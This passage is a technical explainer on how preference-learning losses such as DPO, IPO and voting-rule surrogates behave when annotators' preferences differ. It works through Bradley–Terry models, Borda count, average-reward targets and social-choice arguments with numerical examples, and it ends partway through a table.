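# Loss functions that stay consistent when human preferences differ

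## How does a loss function turn comparisons into a policy?

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model to people's judgements of its answers. These judgements are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A loss function measures the mismatch between the model and the recorded choices, and training lowers the average loss. The usual loss assumes that all annotators share one reward function, a numerical scale of how good each response is. But annotators differ in taste, values and expertise, so the policy that minimises this loss may not be the one its designers intended. Which losses avoid this problem, and what data and assumptions they need, is a question for both statistics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one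 decision.

### From comparisons to rewards

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions change and the user should check recent sources. The annotator picks the second answer, and the label records only that choice, not how much better the answer was. Developers use comparisons anyway because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparisons are also often easier and more reliable than numerical scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

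To learn from these records, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(y) be the reward of response y to a given prompt, and call r(y2) − r(y1) the margin. Under the model, a person prefers y2 to y1 with probability

σ(margin), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A margin of 0 gives an even chance, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, and no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Comparisons do determine the size of the margins, because each margin corresponds to a specific frequency of choice.

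A reward model is a network that maps a prompt and a response to a number. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the other response) over the dataset. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

### From rewards to a policy

A policy π gives each possible response y a probability π(y); a language model is a policy in this sense. The policy with the highest expected reward would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, and it could drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. For each prompt the objective is to maximise

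E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over responses of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses, moving to a 90–10 split incurs a penalty of 0.37β in units of reward, where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive as follows. Write the objective as a single sum and take out the factor −β:

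−β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

The bracket is the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Those divisors do not sum to 1, so divide each by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and call the result π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective now equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, only at π = π*. The optimal policy thus multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales. Suppose there are two responses, the reference gives the better one, y2, a probability of 0.10, the margin is 1 and β = 1. Then π*(y2) is 0.23, so y2 is more likely than before but still less likely than the other response.

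Taking logarithms turns the formula round: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Every policy π therefore has an induced reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reward for which π would be optimal. The constant Z is expensive to estimate, since it sums over all possible responses, but it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Define

h = β log(π(y2)/π_ref(y2)) − β log(π(y1)/π_ref(y1)).

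This is the margin in induced reward, and for the optimal policy it equals the true margin.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, replaces the difference of rewards in the reward-model loss with h. Each comparison adds −log σ(h) to the loss if the annotator chose y2 and −log σ(−h) if the annotator chose y1. Training then adjusts the policy itself, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Methods that work this way are called direct alignment methods.

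For a single pair, if a share p of choices favours y2, the expected loss is −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h). Its slope in h is σ(h) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(h) = p, which means h = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p. When everyone shares one reward function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, p = σ(margin), so h equals the margin and DPO arrives at π*. This result depends on p = σ(margin), which fails when people's reward functions differ.

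### Surrogates and consistency

The logistic loss is a surrogate loss, which stands in for the actual goal and can be minimised in practice. Suppose the goal is to order each pair as the annotator did. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write this goal as a 0–1 ranking loss, which is 1 for a wrong order and 0 for a right one. If the annotator chose y2, that loss is 1 at both h = −5 and h = −0.1, and its gradient is zero at both, so gradient-based training can't use it to improve h. The logistic loss falls smoothly as h rises, from 5.01 at h = −5 to 0.74 at h = −0.1 and 0.64 at h = +0.1.

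A loss is consistent for a stated target if its minimiser approaches that target as the data grow without limit. Suppose everyone has a margin of 1, so that 73.1% of choices favour y2. The logistic loss has its minimum at log(0.731/0.269) = 1, which is the margin, so it is consistent in this case. If the loss is instead the squared difference between h and a label of +1 or −1 for each choice, the minimum is at the average label, 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, and the estimate approaches that value rather than 1 as the data grow.

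The squared loss still gets the sign right in this example. A loss is ordinally consistent if it recovers the target's ranking of responses, even if it doesn't recover the size of the differences between them. Those sizes affect the policy. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, h = 0.462 gives y2 a probability of 0.61, whereas the optimal policy gives it 0.73. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim only for ordinal consistency in a mixed population. They find that a naive fit to pooled comparisons from such a population is inconsistent for average utility.

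Whether a loss is consistent depends on the target. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use the rate at which the sign of h agrees with annotators' choices. If h could take any value on any pair, minimising the logistic loss would also maximise this agreement. They bound the shortfall in agreement by √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess of 0.005 allows a shortfall of at most ten percentage points. This standard result for logistic loss is reassuring, but the same loss can be inconsistent when the target is high average reward.

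Consistency also does not determine how accurate a loss is on a finite dataset. With the margin still at 1 and only ten comparisons, all ten favour y2 about 4% of the time. The logistic loss then has no finite minimiser, and h grows without bound. The standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.23 with 100 comparisons and about 0.07 with 1,000. A consistent loss that can use only a small part of a dataset may therefore do worse in practice than a slightly biased loss that uses all of it.

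Error can also come from the model. Wills and colleagues separate three sources: too few comparisons, a network too limited to express the best scores, and preferences that no set of scores can express. More data reduces error from the first and a larger network reduces error from the second, but neither helps with the third. Mohri and Zhong study the second source. The classical guarantees assume that the minimiser can be any function, but a neural network can represent only some functions. If a network can produce only tiny score differences between two near-synonymous responses, scoring them equally gives almost the lowest loss it can reach, even if the resulting order is wrong. Their proof places all the data on one such pair, so it rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset but does not show that DPO usually ranks badly.

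### When people differ

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model a mixed population as a set of user types, groups of people who share a reward function. The Bradley–Terry model holds within each type, and the margin varies between types. Liu and colleagues review models of milder disagreement, in which everyone has the same reward function and annotators differ only in how reliably they follow it. Less reliable annotators make noisier choices, but as long as everyone's reliability is positive, they are all more likely than not to choose the same response. With user types, one group's favorite response can be the one another group most dislikes.

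If annotators' types aren't recorded, the data show only the share of the whole population that prefers y2, which is the average of σ(margin) over types. But if everyone's reward is to count equally, the natural target is the average-reward policy. Putting the average reward into the derivation above gives π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(average reward/β), so h must equal the average of the margin itself, not of σ(margin).

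These two averages carry different information because σ is not a straight line; it is steep near zero and almost flat at the ends. Raising one type's margin from 4 to 8 doubles what that type contributes to the average margin, but lifts its probability of choosing y2 only from 0.982 to 0.9997, which would be hard to detect in a dataset. If two equally common types have margins of 0 and 4, the average margin is 2, and σ(2) = 0.88. But the share preferring y2 is (0.50 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74, whose log-odds are only 1.05. A logistic loss on the pooled choices would therefore fit a margin of 1.05, about half the average.

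With three or more responses, the pooled choices may not fit any Bradley–Terry model. They follow a mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities from several Bradley–Terry models, and *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse. Shirali and colleagues prove that pooled choices may not fit with a cycle of three responses. In a single Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers yi to yj is e^(r(yi)) / (e^(r(yi)) + e^(r(yj))). The product of the probabilities for y1 over y2, y2 over y3 and y3 over y1 therefore has the numerator e^(r(y1) + r(y2) + r(y3)) and a denominator with one factor for each pair. Reversing all three preferences leaves both unchanged, so the two products must be equal, which a mixture does not guarantee.

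Averaging across types breaks the equality. In one example with two equally common types, one type gives y1, y2 and y3 rewards of (1, 2, 3) and the other gives them (1, 2, 4).

| Probability | Rewards (1, 2, 3) | Rewards (1, 2, 4) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| y2 over y3 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.194 |
| y3 over y1 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.917 |
| Product | 0.0637 | 0.0305 | 0.0478 |
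| Product in the other direction | 0.0637 | 0.0305 | 0.0491 |

Both types rank the responses in the same order and differ only over how good y3 is, so the failure does not require them to disagree about the ranking. Wills and colleagues state that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. In the pooled column they sum to about −0.026, which is a small misfit. The example proves that mixtures can violate the model, but it does not show how far real populations depart from it. A larger network cannot remove the misfit, because the differences between any three scores sum to zero around the triangle no matter what produced the scores.

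### A running example

The difference between the two averages matters even with only two responses. In one example, three equally common user types compare y1 and y2. Two have a margin of +1.5, a moderate preference for y2, and the third has a margin of −4, a strong preference for y1. The average margin is (1.5 + 1.5 − 4)/3 = −1/3.

With β = 1, a uniform reference policy and only these two responses, the optimal odds of y2 against y1 are e^(−1/3) = 0.717, so π*(y2) = 0.717/1.717 = 0.417. The average-reward policy gives y1 the larger probability, although two of the three types favour y2, because the third type would lose more from y2 than the other two together would gain. The value 0.417 is the probability with which the policy should produce y2, not the share of people who would choose it. A loss is consistent for the average-reward policy only if its minimum in this example is at h =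 −1/3.

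## Which policy should a loss recover when people disagree?

In the running example, h = −1/3 is correct only if average reward is the right target. A majority vote would choose y2, so a loss built to follow majorities would be consistent for that target if it made h positive. Choosing a target is partly an ethical decision, but it also depends on the data, because some targets involve features of people's rewards that no comparison can reveal.

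### The case for average reward

Comparisons can't locate the zero of a reward scale, so each type's rewards are known only up to a constant, which can differ between types. Shirali and colleagues look for ways of combining the types' rewards that rank responses the same way whatever these constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, the combined reward must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant (an affine combination).

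The proof is easiest to follow if one asks for the same policy, and not only the same ranking. List the types' rewards for one response as a vector r, and let f(r) be the combined reward. The optimal policy depends only on differences in combined reward, so adding a vector of constants c must leave those differences alone:

f(r′ + c) − f(r + c) = f(r′) − f(r).

Setting c = −r gives f(r′) − f(r) = f(r′ − r) − f(0). Now write ψ(r) for f(r) − f(0) and let r′ = r + d. The equation becomes

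ψ(r + d) = ψ(r) + ψ(d),

which is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that doubling r doubles ψ, that halving r halves it, and so on for every fraction. If f is continuous, or never falls when a reward rises, the same rule must hold between the fractions too, and ψ is a weighted sum. The argument also needs a rich set of responses, so that rewards can take any value in some interval.

Requiring only that the ranking stay the same whatever the constants is a slightly weaker condition, which the cube of the average reward also meets even though it is not affine. The cube increases with the average, so it never changes which response comes first, but the policy it produces would shift with the constants.

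Max-min welfare, which picks the response whose worst-off type has the highest reward, fails the test. The running example shows this if we set every type's reward for y1 to zero and then add 5 to both of the third type's rewards.

| | Rewards for y1 | Rewards for y2 | Lowest reward (y1, y2) | Average reward (y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, −4 | 0, −4 | 0, −0.33 |
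| Third type + 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 0, 1 | 1.67, 1.33 |

The two rows describe people who make exactly the same choices, yet max-min selects y1 in the first and y2 in the second. The average reward of y1 exceeds that of y2 by 1/3 in both rows. Nash welfare, the product of the types' rewards, has the same problem as max-min. The product is 125 for y1, with rewards of (5, 5, 5), and 42 for y2, with rewards of (6.5, 6.5, 1). Adding 10 to the third type's rewards changes the products to 375 and 465, so Nash welfare also switches from y1 to y2.

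The theorem does not specify the weights. Equal weights come from a separate principle, that each person should count the same, and Shirali and colleagues argue that any other weighting would need a strong justification.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, up to a constant, if each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, society does too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Aouad and colleagues cite this theorem to justify average utility as their target. The theorem suits language models quite well, since a policy is a lottery over responses.

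The premise most open to dispute is that society should rank lotteries by expected utility. If two people each want a different response, expected utility never ranks a coin toss above both responses, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fairer because it gives each person a chance will reject the premise, and therefore the theorem.

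### Comparing strength of preference through noise

Both arguments also face a problem of scale. Doubling one person's utilities does not change how that person ranks lotteries, so the weights in Harsanyi's sum have no definite meaning until the scales are fixed. Preference learning fixes the scales through the noise in people's choices. A margin of 1 is the difference in utility at which a person chooses the better response 73% of the time, and Shirali and colleagues assume that this relation is the same for every type.

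Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, consider annotators who differ only in reliability. They represent reliability as a scale that multiplies the margin, so an annotator chooses y2 with probability σ(scale × margin). The scale depends on background features such as age. Because only the product affects choices, Liu, Lu and Sun have to assume that part of the scale is known in advance to separate it from the margin.

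A wrong scale can reverse the ranking when there are user types, though it does little harm in their model, where everyone shares one reward function. Suppose the third type's true margin is −2 in units comparable across people, but its members choose with half as much noise as everyone else. They then choose y2 with probability σ(2 × −2) = σ(−4), or 1.8% of the time, as in the running example. The comparable average is (1.5 + 1.5 − 2)/3 = +1/3, and the optimal policy gives y2 a probability of 0.583. Anyone who assumes equal noise will compute −1/3 and 0.417. Collecting more comparisons cannot settle which is right, even if every label records the annotator's type.

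The estimated average is still a weighted sum, so it satisfies the affine-aggregation theorem, but its weights now reflect how consistently each type chooses. One could try to prevent this by also requiring that rescaling one type's rewards never change the ranking. Only weighted sums that ignore all but one type would meet that requirement, because enlarging a type's margins enough lets it decide every dispute.

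One argument for using average reward as the target is that people choose more consistently when they care more, so the noise in their choices carries information about strength of preference. That is plausible, but expertise and attention also make choices more consistent. The average-reward target therefore needs a substantial assumption about noise that comparisons alone can't check, and the consistency results for average reward depend on it.

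### Protecting the worst-off type

There is a serious ethical case for max-min welfare, despite its problem with constants. If 90% of people gain 1 from a response and 10% lose 8, the average gain is 0.1, so the average-reward target favours the response even though it seriously harms a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues responded to this kind of concern in 2024 with a method called MaxMin-RLHF, which Shirali and colleagues cite as an example of what their theorem excludes.

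To use max-min, a designer has to choose a zero point for each type's reward. The designer could measure each type's reward as a gain or loss relative to the reference policy, which cancels the unknown constant. In the running example, with a uniform reference, raising the probability of y2 harms the third type and lowering it harms the other two, so the max-min policy leaves the reference unchanged. This protects every type from loss, but training then does nothing whenever types disagree about the only two responses available.

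Another possibility is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the reward a type loses because the policy doesn't always give its favourite response. The constant cancels here as well. If the policy produces y2 with probability q, the first two types each have a regret of 1.5(1 − q) and the third has 4q. The largest regret is lowest at q = 0.27, where all three types have a regret of 1.09. In 2024, Chidambaram and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that minimises a form of worst-case regret. It uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between guessing annotators' hidden types and refitting the model.

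The theorem does not apply to these versions because it covers only rules that combine the rewards of one response at a time, and a baseline or a regret also uses the rewards of other responses. These versions still compare the size of gains and losses across people, so unequal noise remains a problem. They also require a separate estimate for each type, because the designer wants to raise the minimum across types. A loss on pooled comparisons does not provide these estimates, since it fits only one margin per pair.

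### Borda count and maximal lotteries

Voting rules don't need to put rewards on a common scale, because they work from the share of people who prefer one response to another. The Borda count of a response is the probability that a random person prefers it to an alternative from the dataset. Like regret, it depends on the other responses, so the affine-aggregation theorem doesn't apply to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its appeal as broad acceptability. Responses with a high Borda count tend to be compromises that no group strongly opposes, and polarising responses rank lower. The classic criticism is that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

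Borda count is also practical because DPO already ranks responses by it when data are plentiful, and anonymous comparisons are enough to estimate it. Identity preference optimisation, another direct alignment method, uses it as an explicit objective. However, the ranking depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In the running example, y2 beats y1 with probability (0.818 + 0.818 + 0.018)/3 = 0.551, so Borda count favours y2, whereas average reward favours y1.

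With only two responses, all the common voting rules agree with the majority. They give different answers when majorities form a cycle. Suppose everyone chooses without noise, and 20% of people rank three responses y1 > y2 > y3, 35% rank them y2 > y3 > y1, and 45% rank them y3 > y1 > y2. Then 65% prefer y1 to y2, 55% prefer y2 to y3, and 80% prefer y3 to y1.

| Rule | Principle | Result |
|---|---|---|
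| Borda | Highest average share of wins over the other responses | y3 (0.625), y2 (0.450), y1 (0.425) |
| Copeland | Most majority contests won | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | The ranking with the fewest disagreements with people's comparisons | y3, y1, y2 |
| Maximal lottery | The mixture of responses that no response beats on average | 10% y1, 60% y2, 30% y3 |

Average reward has no entry because the shares don't determine it. Any of the three responses could have the highest average, depending on how strongly each group feels.

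*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines the maximal lottery as an equilibrium strategy, possibly a randomised one, of a two-player game. Each player picks a response, and a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the other one. The mixture in the table is an equilibrium strategy because its expected payoff is zero against each of y1, y2 and y3. For example, against an opponent who always picks y1, a player using the mixture picks y2 60% of the time and loses by 30 points, and picks y3 30% of the time and wins by 60 points, so the expected payoff is −0.18 + 0.18 = 0.

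The strongest argument for targeting the maximal lottery is that when a random person compares a response drawn from it with one drawn from any other policy, the lottery's response wins at least half the time, counting ties as half a win. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the lottery always produces that response.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the idea to language models. It looks for an equilibrium in a game between two policies, both kept close to the reference policy. The method uses the pairwise preference shares directly instead of first compressing them into one reward per response, so it can represent cycles, which no single reward function can do. Gölz and colleagues also defend it in terms of average utility, because it has the best possible worst-case guarantee when comparisons are anonymous.

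That guarantee does not make Nash learning consistent for average reward. Without the constraint on distance from the reference, it would always produce y2 in the running example, because 55.1% of choices favour y2, and it would still do so if the third type's margin were −40 instead of −4. Designers who think strong objections should count for more than mild ones have a reason to reject Nash learning, as do those who want a fixed ranking.

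### Losses that imitate voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try to build the choice of voting rule into the loss. They construct two losses, Soft Kemeny and Soft Copeland, that a developer can minimise by gradient descent on individual comparisons.

Soft Kemeny is a smooth version of the 0–1 ranking loss. If the annotator chose y2, the loss is σ(−h/τ), where the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss changes at h = 0. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.007 at h = 0.5 and 0.993 at h = −0.5, so it nearly counts errors but still has a gradient. As τ falls to zero, the expected loss becomes the expected rate of disagreement with annotators. An and colleagues prove that any tie-free limit of the minimisers gives a ranking with the least disagreement among those the model can represent. If the dataset covers all pairs equally often, minimising this disagreement is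 Kemeny's rule.

The theorem establishes ordinal consistency for the Kemeny ranking but does not address the size of the margins. For a single pair in which a share p of choices favours y2, the expected Soft Kemeny loss is p + (1 − 2p)σ(h/τ). When p is above one half, this expected loss keeps falling as h rises and never reaches a minimum. In the running example, 55.1% of choices favour y2, so minimising the loss would push h towards infinity, and a direct alignment method with this loss would move all the probability to y2. Something else, such as a penalty on large margins, has to determine how far the policy moves.

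Soft Copeland includes such a penalty. When the annotator chose y2, the loss is

−tanh[b(σ(h/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)h²,

where b controls how quickly the loss flattens and λ sets the penalty. An and colleagues prove that for one pair the best h is finite and has the sign of the majority. That falls short of Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins across all pairs. In a cycle, no set of scores can give every pair its majority's sign. A second theorem does recover a count of wins, but it counts how often a response's learned reward exceeds that of other responses, and those are not contests decided by people.

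A short calculation suggests that the Soft Copeland loss targets Kemeny's ranking rather than Copeland's. As b grows and the penalty vanishes, the loss on each comparison tends to −1 if the model orders it correctly and +1 if it orders it wrongly, which is twice the 0–1 loss minus one. Summed over all pairs, this has the same minimiser as Kemeny's objective. In the cycle above, Soft Copeland would then rank y3 first, y1 second and y2 third, whereas Copeland's rule declares a tie.

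The experiments use synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine responses and fit a separate score to each response, without a language model. Soft Kemeny comes closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss does. When several hidden groups supply the comparisons, soft Kemeny always selects a response that beats all others by a majority, if there is one. An and colleagues also report that the logistic loss does poorly when preferences are transitive. This is surprising because, if pairwise probabilities rise with differences in a single utility and the data cover all pairs evenly, Borda and Kemeny agree and the logistic loss should find their common ranking. The gap in that setting may come from sampling or optimisation, so it is weak evidence about which ranking each loss targets.

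Developers can implement Copeland's rule more directly by changing the labels. They collect several judgements of each pair, replace them with the majority's choice, and then fit the ordinary logistic loss. A response's Borda count on the new labels is the share of majority contests it wins, which is its Copeland score. Many prominent alignment projects may have adopted a voting rule unintentionally, since Halpern and colleagues report that they already take majority votes in this way and treat the disagreement as noise.

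### When a loss reverses a unanimous preference

All of these targets share a minimal requirement called Pareto optimality, under which y2 should rank above y1 if everyone prefers y2. Average reward meets this requirement because an average of positive margins is positive. An and colleagues say the logistic loss meets it too, which is correct if the reward model can give each response any score. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the logistic loss can violate Pareto optimality when the reward model is more limited. They study what an existing loss guarantees for a given model and dataset, and do not construct a new loss.

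The voters here are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle ranks every pair of responses. The mathematics would be the same if the voters were types of user. Each response is a point in a space of features, and each voter prefers responses that lie further in a particular direction.

A numerical example of the simplest case of their construction shows how the failure arises. Each response has a score on two principles, and the first principle has two thirds of the votes. Response A is at (0, 0), B at (0.001, 0.001), C at (1.521, −2.042) and D at (1.876, −2.752). Both principles favour B over A. In every other comparison, one response is better on the first principle but worse by a larger amount on the second, and the majority of votes favours that response. The linear reward that best fits all six comparisons under the logistic loss is roughly −0.9 times the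 first score minus 0.9 times the second. It gives C about 0.53 and D about 0.87, close to the ideal values for that pattern of votes. But it falls when either score rises, so it ranks B below A.

Responses A and B are so close that reversing them adds very little to the loss. A reward of 0.4 times the first score ranks B correctly, and its total loss is only about 0.3% higher than that of the reversed reward. With a finite dataset, chance could determine which of the two has the lower loss. The example shows that the loss isn't guaranteed to preserve unanimous preferences, but it gives little reason to expect that trained models often reverse clear ones.

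Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible model doesn't restore the guarantee of Pareto optimality. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, every strictly convex loss that is bounded below and penalises errors at zero can violate Pareto optimality on some dataset. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable bound on the parameters. The dataset grows with the model in these proofs, so a large enough network could fit any single counterexample. They conjecture that the failure extends to transformers of fixed size.

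Changing the comparisons works better than changing the model. Each comparison can be represented as an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, a linear reward that minimises any convex, nondecreasing loss meeting similar conditions respects every unanimous preference, provided at least two voters differ. Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the arrows before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

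Even ideal data do not make these losses follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the losses should. If a share p of voters favors one direction and the rest favor another, strict majority rule requires the reward to jump from one direction to the other as p passes one half. Many designers would want it to change gradually. Average reward changes gradually, and for the same reason it can overrule a majority.

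### Reproducing the responses people prefer

Some researchers claim consistency for methods that don't assume a Bradley–Terry model. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) start from responses individually labeled as preferred or non-preferred. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the distribution of preferred responses, p⁺, and the distribution of non-preferred responses, p⁻, with π_ref = αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻. They aim for a policy equal to p⁺.

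Write T for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A preferred response adds (1 + α)log(1 + e^T) − T to the loss, and a non-preferred response adds (1 − α)log(1 + e^T). For a given y, the slope of the expected loss in T is zero when

σ(T)[p⁺(y) + π_ref(y)] = p⁺(y).

Solving for T gives e^T = p⁺(y)/π_ref(y), so π(y) = p⁺(y). This derivation doesn't depend on how annotators choose, so it still holds when they disagree. Takahashi and colleagues bound the estimation error by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, plus a term for what the model can't represent. An earlier method used the ratio p⁻/p⁺, which can grow without limit. They instead use p⁺/π_ref, which keeps training stable because it never exceeds 1/α.

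The mixture assumption is restrictive because it gives every prompt the same share α of preferred responses, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may violate it. The method still did well in tests with an automatic judge. After training on one dataset of helpfulness labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a win rate of 17.3%, against 15.7% for the earlier ratio method. On a second dataset, the two methods were about equal. These tests measure general answer quality, not how the policy treats people who disagree.

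The loss recovers the distribution of answers that annotators preferred, which differs from the policy that serves them best. Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses drawn independently from the reference policy. Half of all responses are then preferred, so α = 1/2, and p⁺(y) equals 2 × π_ref(y) × the Borda count of y, if a response drawn against itself counts as a tie. In the running example, this gives y2 a probability of 0.526, compared with 0.417 under the average-reward policy. Even if all three types overwhelmingly preferred y2, its target probability would be only 0.75, because a quarter of the pairs would contain y1 twice.

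## What does the ordinary logistic loss learn from pooled comparisons?

In the running example, 55.1% of pooled choices favour y2. The logistic loss has its minimum at the log-odds of that share, so DPO fits h = log(0.551/0.449) = +0.205. The average margin is −1/3, so the fit has the wrong sign. More comparisons would not correct the sign, because the estimate converges to +0.205.

With a uniform reference policy, y2's probability is σ(h/β), so a weaker penalty for leaving the reference (smaller β) widens the gap between the two policies.

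| β | Probability of y2 under DPO | Probability of y2 under the average-reward policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 0.886 | 0.034 |

A more negative margin for the third type would hardly change the fit. If it were −40 instead of −4, the average margin would fall to −12.3, but the fitted margin h would fall only from 0.205 to 0.181. Aouad and colleagues give a similar example in which 70% of people have a margin of 1 and the other 30% have a large negative margin. The first group's choices of y2 alone make up 0.7 × 0.731 = 51.2% of all choices, so the fitted margin stays positive however negative the second group's margin is.

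### Why the fit follows the Borda count

With more than two responses, one set of scores has to account for every pair at once. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D and ask a random person to choose. Let s(y) be the fitted score of response y, which for DPO is its induced reward, and let P(y ≻ y′) be the share of people who would choose y over y′. With unlimited data, the slope of the expected loss in s(y) is proportional to

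Σ D(y′) [σ(s(y) − s(y′)) − P(y ≻ y′)],

where the sum runs over all responses y′. At the minimum this slope is zero for every y, so

Σ D(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = Σ D(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is the overall win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. The fit therefore matches every response's overall win rate, even if it is wrong about particular pairs.

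Let G(t) = Σ D(y′) σ(t − s(y′)), which is increasing in t and is the same function for every response. The left-hand side is G(s(y)), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Rajkumar and Agarwal published a related result in 2014 but did not consider differences between people. The 2023 theorem assumes that developers sample pairs uniformly and that the reward model can give each response any score. Its loss includes a small penalty on squared scores, because without the penalty the loss has no minimum when one response always wins. The penalty's slope also increases with s(y), so the argument still holds.

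Shirali and colleagues restate the result for DPO and for any distribution D. For DPO, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) follows the Borda ranking, so the response with the highest Borda count gains the most relative to the reference policy. It may still be less likely than a response that had a high probability under the reference policy.

The theorem covers more than differences between annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. A dataset that mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness has hidden context even if one person labels all of it. In their example of differences between people, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of these students prefer other information to details of the Pell Grant, a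 US aid programme for low-income students. The trained assistant therefore mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need it.

Pooling alone does not cause this problem. If people reported rewards as numbers, a least-squares fit to the pooled numbers would converge to their average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also show. In the running example, reported margins of 1.5, 1.5 and −4 would give −1/3. But people would have to use the same numerical scale.

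Pooling comparisons causes little trouble if all the margins are small. Near zero, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so P(y ≻ y′) is close to 1/2 plus a quarter of the average margin. Borda count and average reward then rank responses the same way, except perhaps when two are nearly tied. They can disagree clearly only when people have different rewards and some margins are large enough that σ is no longer close to linear.

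### A loss that targets the Borda count directly

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss. Each comparison adds (h − 1/2)² to the loss if the annotator chose y2 and (h + 1/2)² if they chose y1. If annotators choose y2 in a share p of comparisons, the slope of the expected loss is 2h − (2p − 1), so the minimum is at h = p − 1/2.

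With many responses, the same calculation gives a fitted score of exactly the Borda count plus a constant. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write out the resulting policy, which in the notation used here is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Borda count of y / β).

This policy maximises the expected Borda count minus the KL penalty. IPO is therefore consistent for that target and recovers the size of the differences in Borda count, whereas DPO recovers only the Borda ranking.

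Like the squared loss with labels of +1 and −1, IPO doesn't recover the size of reward margins even when everyone agrees. It fits a margin of 0.231 when the shared margin is 1. In the running example it fits 0.051. This has the wrong sign for average reward, but it gives y2 a probability of only 0.513 at β = 1. One advantage over the logistic loss is that IPO's fitted margin stays finite, at 1/2, even if every comparison of a pair favours y2.

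### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

A Borda count is an average over the responses in the dataset, so it can change when developers sample different responses. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common types and three responses.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

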